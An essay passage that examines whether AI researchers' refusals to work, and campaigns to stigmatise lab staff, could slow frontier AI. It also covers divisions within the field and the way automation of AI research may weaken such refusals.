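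Even some researchers who fear the worst have high thresholds for refusing. Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes one signer of the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who described a "deadly race" but added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed, and both direct research that the letter's supporters hope governments will one day be able to slow.

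Wiblin thinks the labs are already vulnerable to their staff's opinion. He argues that outside criticism has achieved a lot for little effort, partly because many people in the companies want to do right, and partly because the companies fear that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Consistent with this, OpenAI dropped its threat to departing employees' equity within days of the threat becoming public, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of its draft bill.

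Hiring figures would be better evidence, and those available don't show that conscientious refusals have caused a shortage of researchers. SignalFire's retention figures, in which Anthropic did best, cover recruits who joined before the break-ins and resignations of 2026, so later figures could differ. Any change would also reflect share prices and rivals' offers, and a lab's own account of why people turned it down may be unreliable.

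### The dispute over shaming

Some campaigners want to use stigma to deter people from working at AI labs. The best known is Geoffrey Miller, an American psychologist who predicted in 2023 that a public backlash could slow AI more than strict regulation would. If people came to see AI research as evil, he argued, friends and partners would avoid researchers, investors would worry about their own reputations, and landlords, lawyers and banks would decline the business. Governments would also find it easier to agree on a ban, as they did on chemical weapons after the First World War made people regard them with horror. He thought AI researchers would be easy to deter because they are used to admiration and could find other well-paid work in computing.

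By 2025 he was urging others to start the backlash themselves. He argues that people judge other people, not abstract risks, so nobody will believe a campaigner who says an industry may kill everyone's children but stays friends with the people doing it. He wants the backlash to include safety staff at the labs, whose work he regards as public relations. After they have felt the shame, he would let them redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their employers.

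Several people who share Miller's fear of superintelligence objected. One would condemn the work but not the researcher, to keep the conversation open. Another pointed out that if you persuade a community to shun somebody who turns out to be innocent, an apology is not enough to undo it. Miller answered that a decade of friendly persuasion had failed, including sending well-meaning people into the labs, and that campaigners should polarise the issue while they still could.

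A capabilities researcher at Anthropic wrote that it takes less of a moral failing to work at an AI lab than at a tobacco company, and that the world would be much safer if evil people were the only ones who could end it. He would reserve condemnation for particular acts, such as a company breaking a commitment or a person saying something false to please an employer. He thought there was about a 25% chance that his own work was a terrible mistake. Miller replied that tobacco kills about eight million people a year while superintelligence could kill eight billion, and that tobacco workers look worse only because campaigners have already stigmatised them.

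Shaming can also affect the wrong people. In the same debate, an alignment researcher at OpenAI answered that he worked there because he took the risk seriously, and that the attacks made him less willing to deal with the people behind them. People who train models and think the danger absurd were probably not reading the thread. Those who hear the charge first and feel it most already accept much of the argument, and at a lab many of them work on safety. Similarly, in Schneider's experiments, an immoral job put off honest participants more than those who had lied for money. A stigma could therefore drive out the people most likely to object from inside, while the rest keep working.

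Stigma might also strengthen the resolve of those who remained, as it did in the tainted occupations that Ashforth and Kreiner studied. Miller likewise observes that researchers in some controversial fields, such as the study of race differences, are thick-skinned because the stigma drove out those who minded it. If the same happened in AI, the people left to build superintelligence would be unusually stubborn.

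Andreoni and colleagues give another reason for caution. When group members set the penalties for differing from the majority, those who liked the old option chose high penalties. Members who wanted change began to do the same, to avoid the costs of a disorderly transition. Five of the six groups then kept an option that nearly everyone disliked. At frontier labs today, the majority is building superintelligence, so harsher social penalties are likely to hurt dissenters first.

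Even if shaming reached the right people, it might be too weak. One of Miller's critics pointed out that many people look down on the pornography industry, yet it still attracts customers, money and skilled staff. He thought stigma would hinder AI only if it were as strong and universal as the taboo on incest. Miller replied that a few people with cheap equipment can make a pornographic film, whereas an advanced AI system needs large investors, scarce specialists and companies that rent out computers, any of whom might withdraw.

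Miller is right that frontier AI has more points at which disapproval could have an effect. But the critic's main claim, that weak stigma does little where there is a lot of money, fits the evidence from tobacco. Tobacco companies paid executives more and filled the posts. AI labs have far more money to offer, and customers who might be embarrassed to use a chatbot can use it in private, as people do with pornography.

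A stigma could build on public opinion. Common Dreams reports that 68% of the more than 1,300 likely American voters polled by Data for Progress said they would support the Sanders and Casar bill. However, voters can support a ban without thinking badly of a neighbour who works at OpenAI. Condemning particular acts looks more promising than condemning people, because staff can agree with the criticism without thinking themselves bad people, and can press the company to stop.

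### What divides the field

In Granovetter's model of crowds, each person can see how many others have joined, but researchers mostly see what their own team and friends do. Refusals can therefore stop spreading at the edge of such a group even if people beyond it would have joined.

Refusals may not spread easily from safety staff to capabilities staff. Safety staff probably speak out more readily, but capabilities staff, who could stop a training run, need to see colleagues who do the same work refuse.

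Another division runs between companies. The Anthropic researcher who defended lab workers also thought that doing capabilities work at other labs was probably quite bad for the world. If many researchers think this way, condemnation of OpenAI will send people to Anthropic, and the number building frontier AI will stay the same. Staff who feel they have already made the ethical choice by changing employers may be less willing to make a further sacrifice.

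"Safe superintelligence" presents the same difficulty for the whole field. Tegmark divides people who worry about AI into those who want to build superintelligence safely before somebody worse does, and those who want nobody to race towards it. Both groups signed the 2023 statement on extinction. When he offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the American frontier labs, none of them signed. To establish a norm against uncontrolled superintelligence, its supporters would have to persuade the first group that a company must prove its system will be safe before building it, and that intending to make it safe is not enough.

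Refusals elsewhere would put less pressure on Chinese researchers, since most of the people whose opinions affect their careers live in China. Agreement is still possible among senior scientists. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. But most of them were academics, and an engineer at DeepSeek would lose more by acting on the statement than a professor did by signing it. American refusals alone, however many, would not be enough for Americans who would stop only if their Chinese counterparts did.

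### How long refusal will matter

Refusal works by withholding labour, and AI systems are taking over some of that labour. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, urges lab staff to act soon because self-improving AI could begin to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

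The figures need some discounting. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised it. Help Net Security reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed a person to intervene, and OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In the Cybernews survey, about a quarter of respondents thought that AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35% expected this to take three to 25 years.

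How automation affects a walkout depends on whether AI can take over the work that people still do. Suppose 30% of a lab's researchers refuse to work. If people and AI systems contribute separately, the lab loses 30% of its research when people do all of it, 22% when AI does 26%, and 6% when AI does 80%. But if every project still needs a person to choose the question and judge the answer, the lab loses 30% of its projects, however much of the work in between AI does. Each remaining researcher would then matter more than before, until a model could also choose the questions and judge the answers.

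Automation would also reduce the number of people a lab has to persuade. A norm that left only 50 people willing to do frontier work would cripple a lab today. But 50 might be enough if AI did most of the research, and a lab could easily afford to make them very rich. The lab would also have fewer employees who could see something alarming and tell the public.

A norm against building superintelligence could arrive too late. The AMA's rule on executions was in place for 30 years before it led to a real penalty. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which a delay between supporting a change and the change itself made people stick with a norm they disliked. Letting them talk helped them choose better norms, but not reliably when they were unsure whether the change would come. AI lab staff would face the same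 uncertainty if they signed a pledge that may take effect in a year, at companies that may need them less by then.

Alexander suggests that organised employees demand the information needed to measure how fast AI is speeding up its own development and to see how each lab divides its computing power. Employees could ask for these figures without agreeing about the risk of extinction, and anyone deciding whether to refuse now or wait for others would need them to judge how much time is left.
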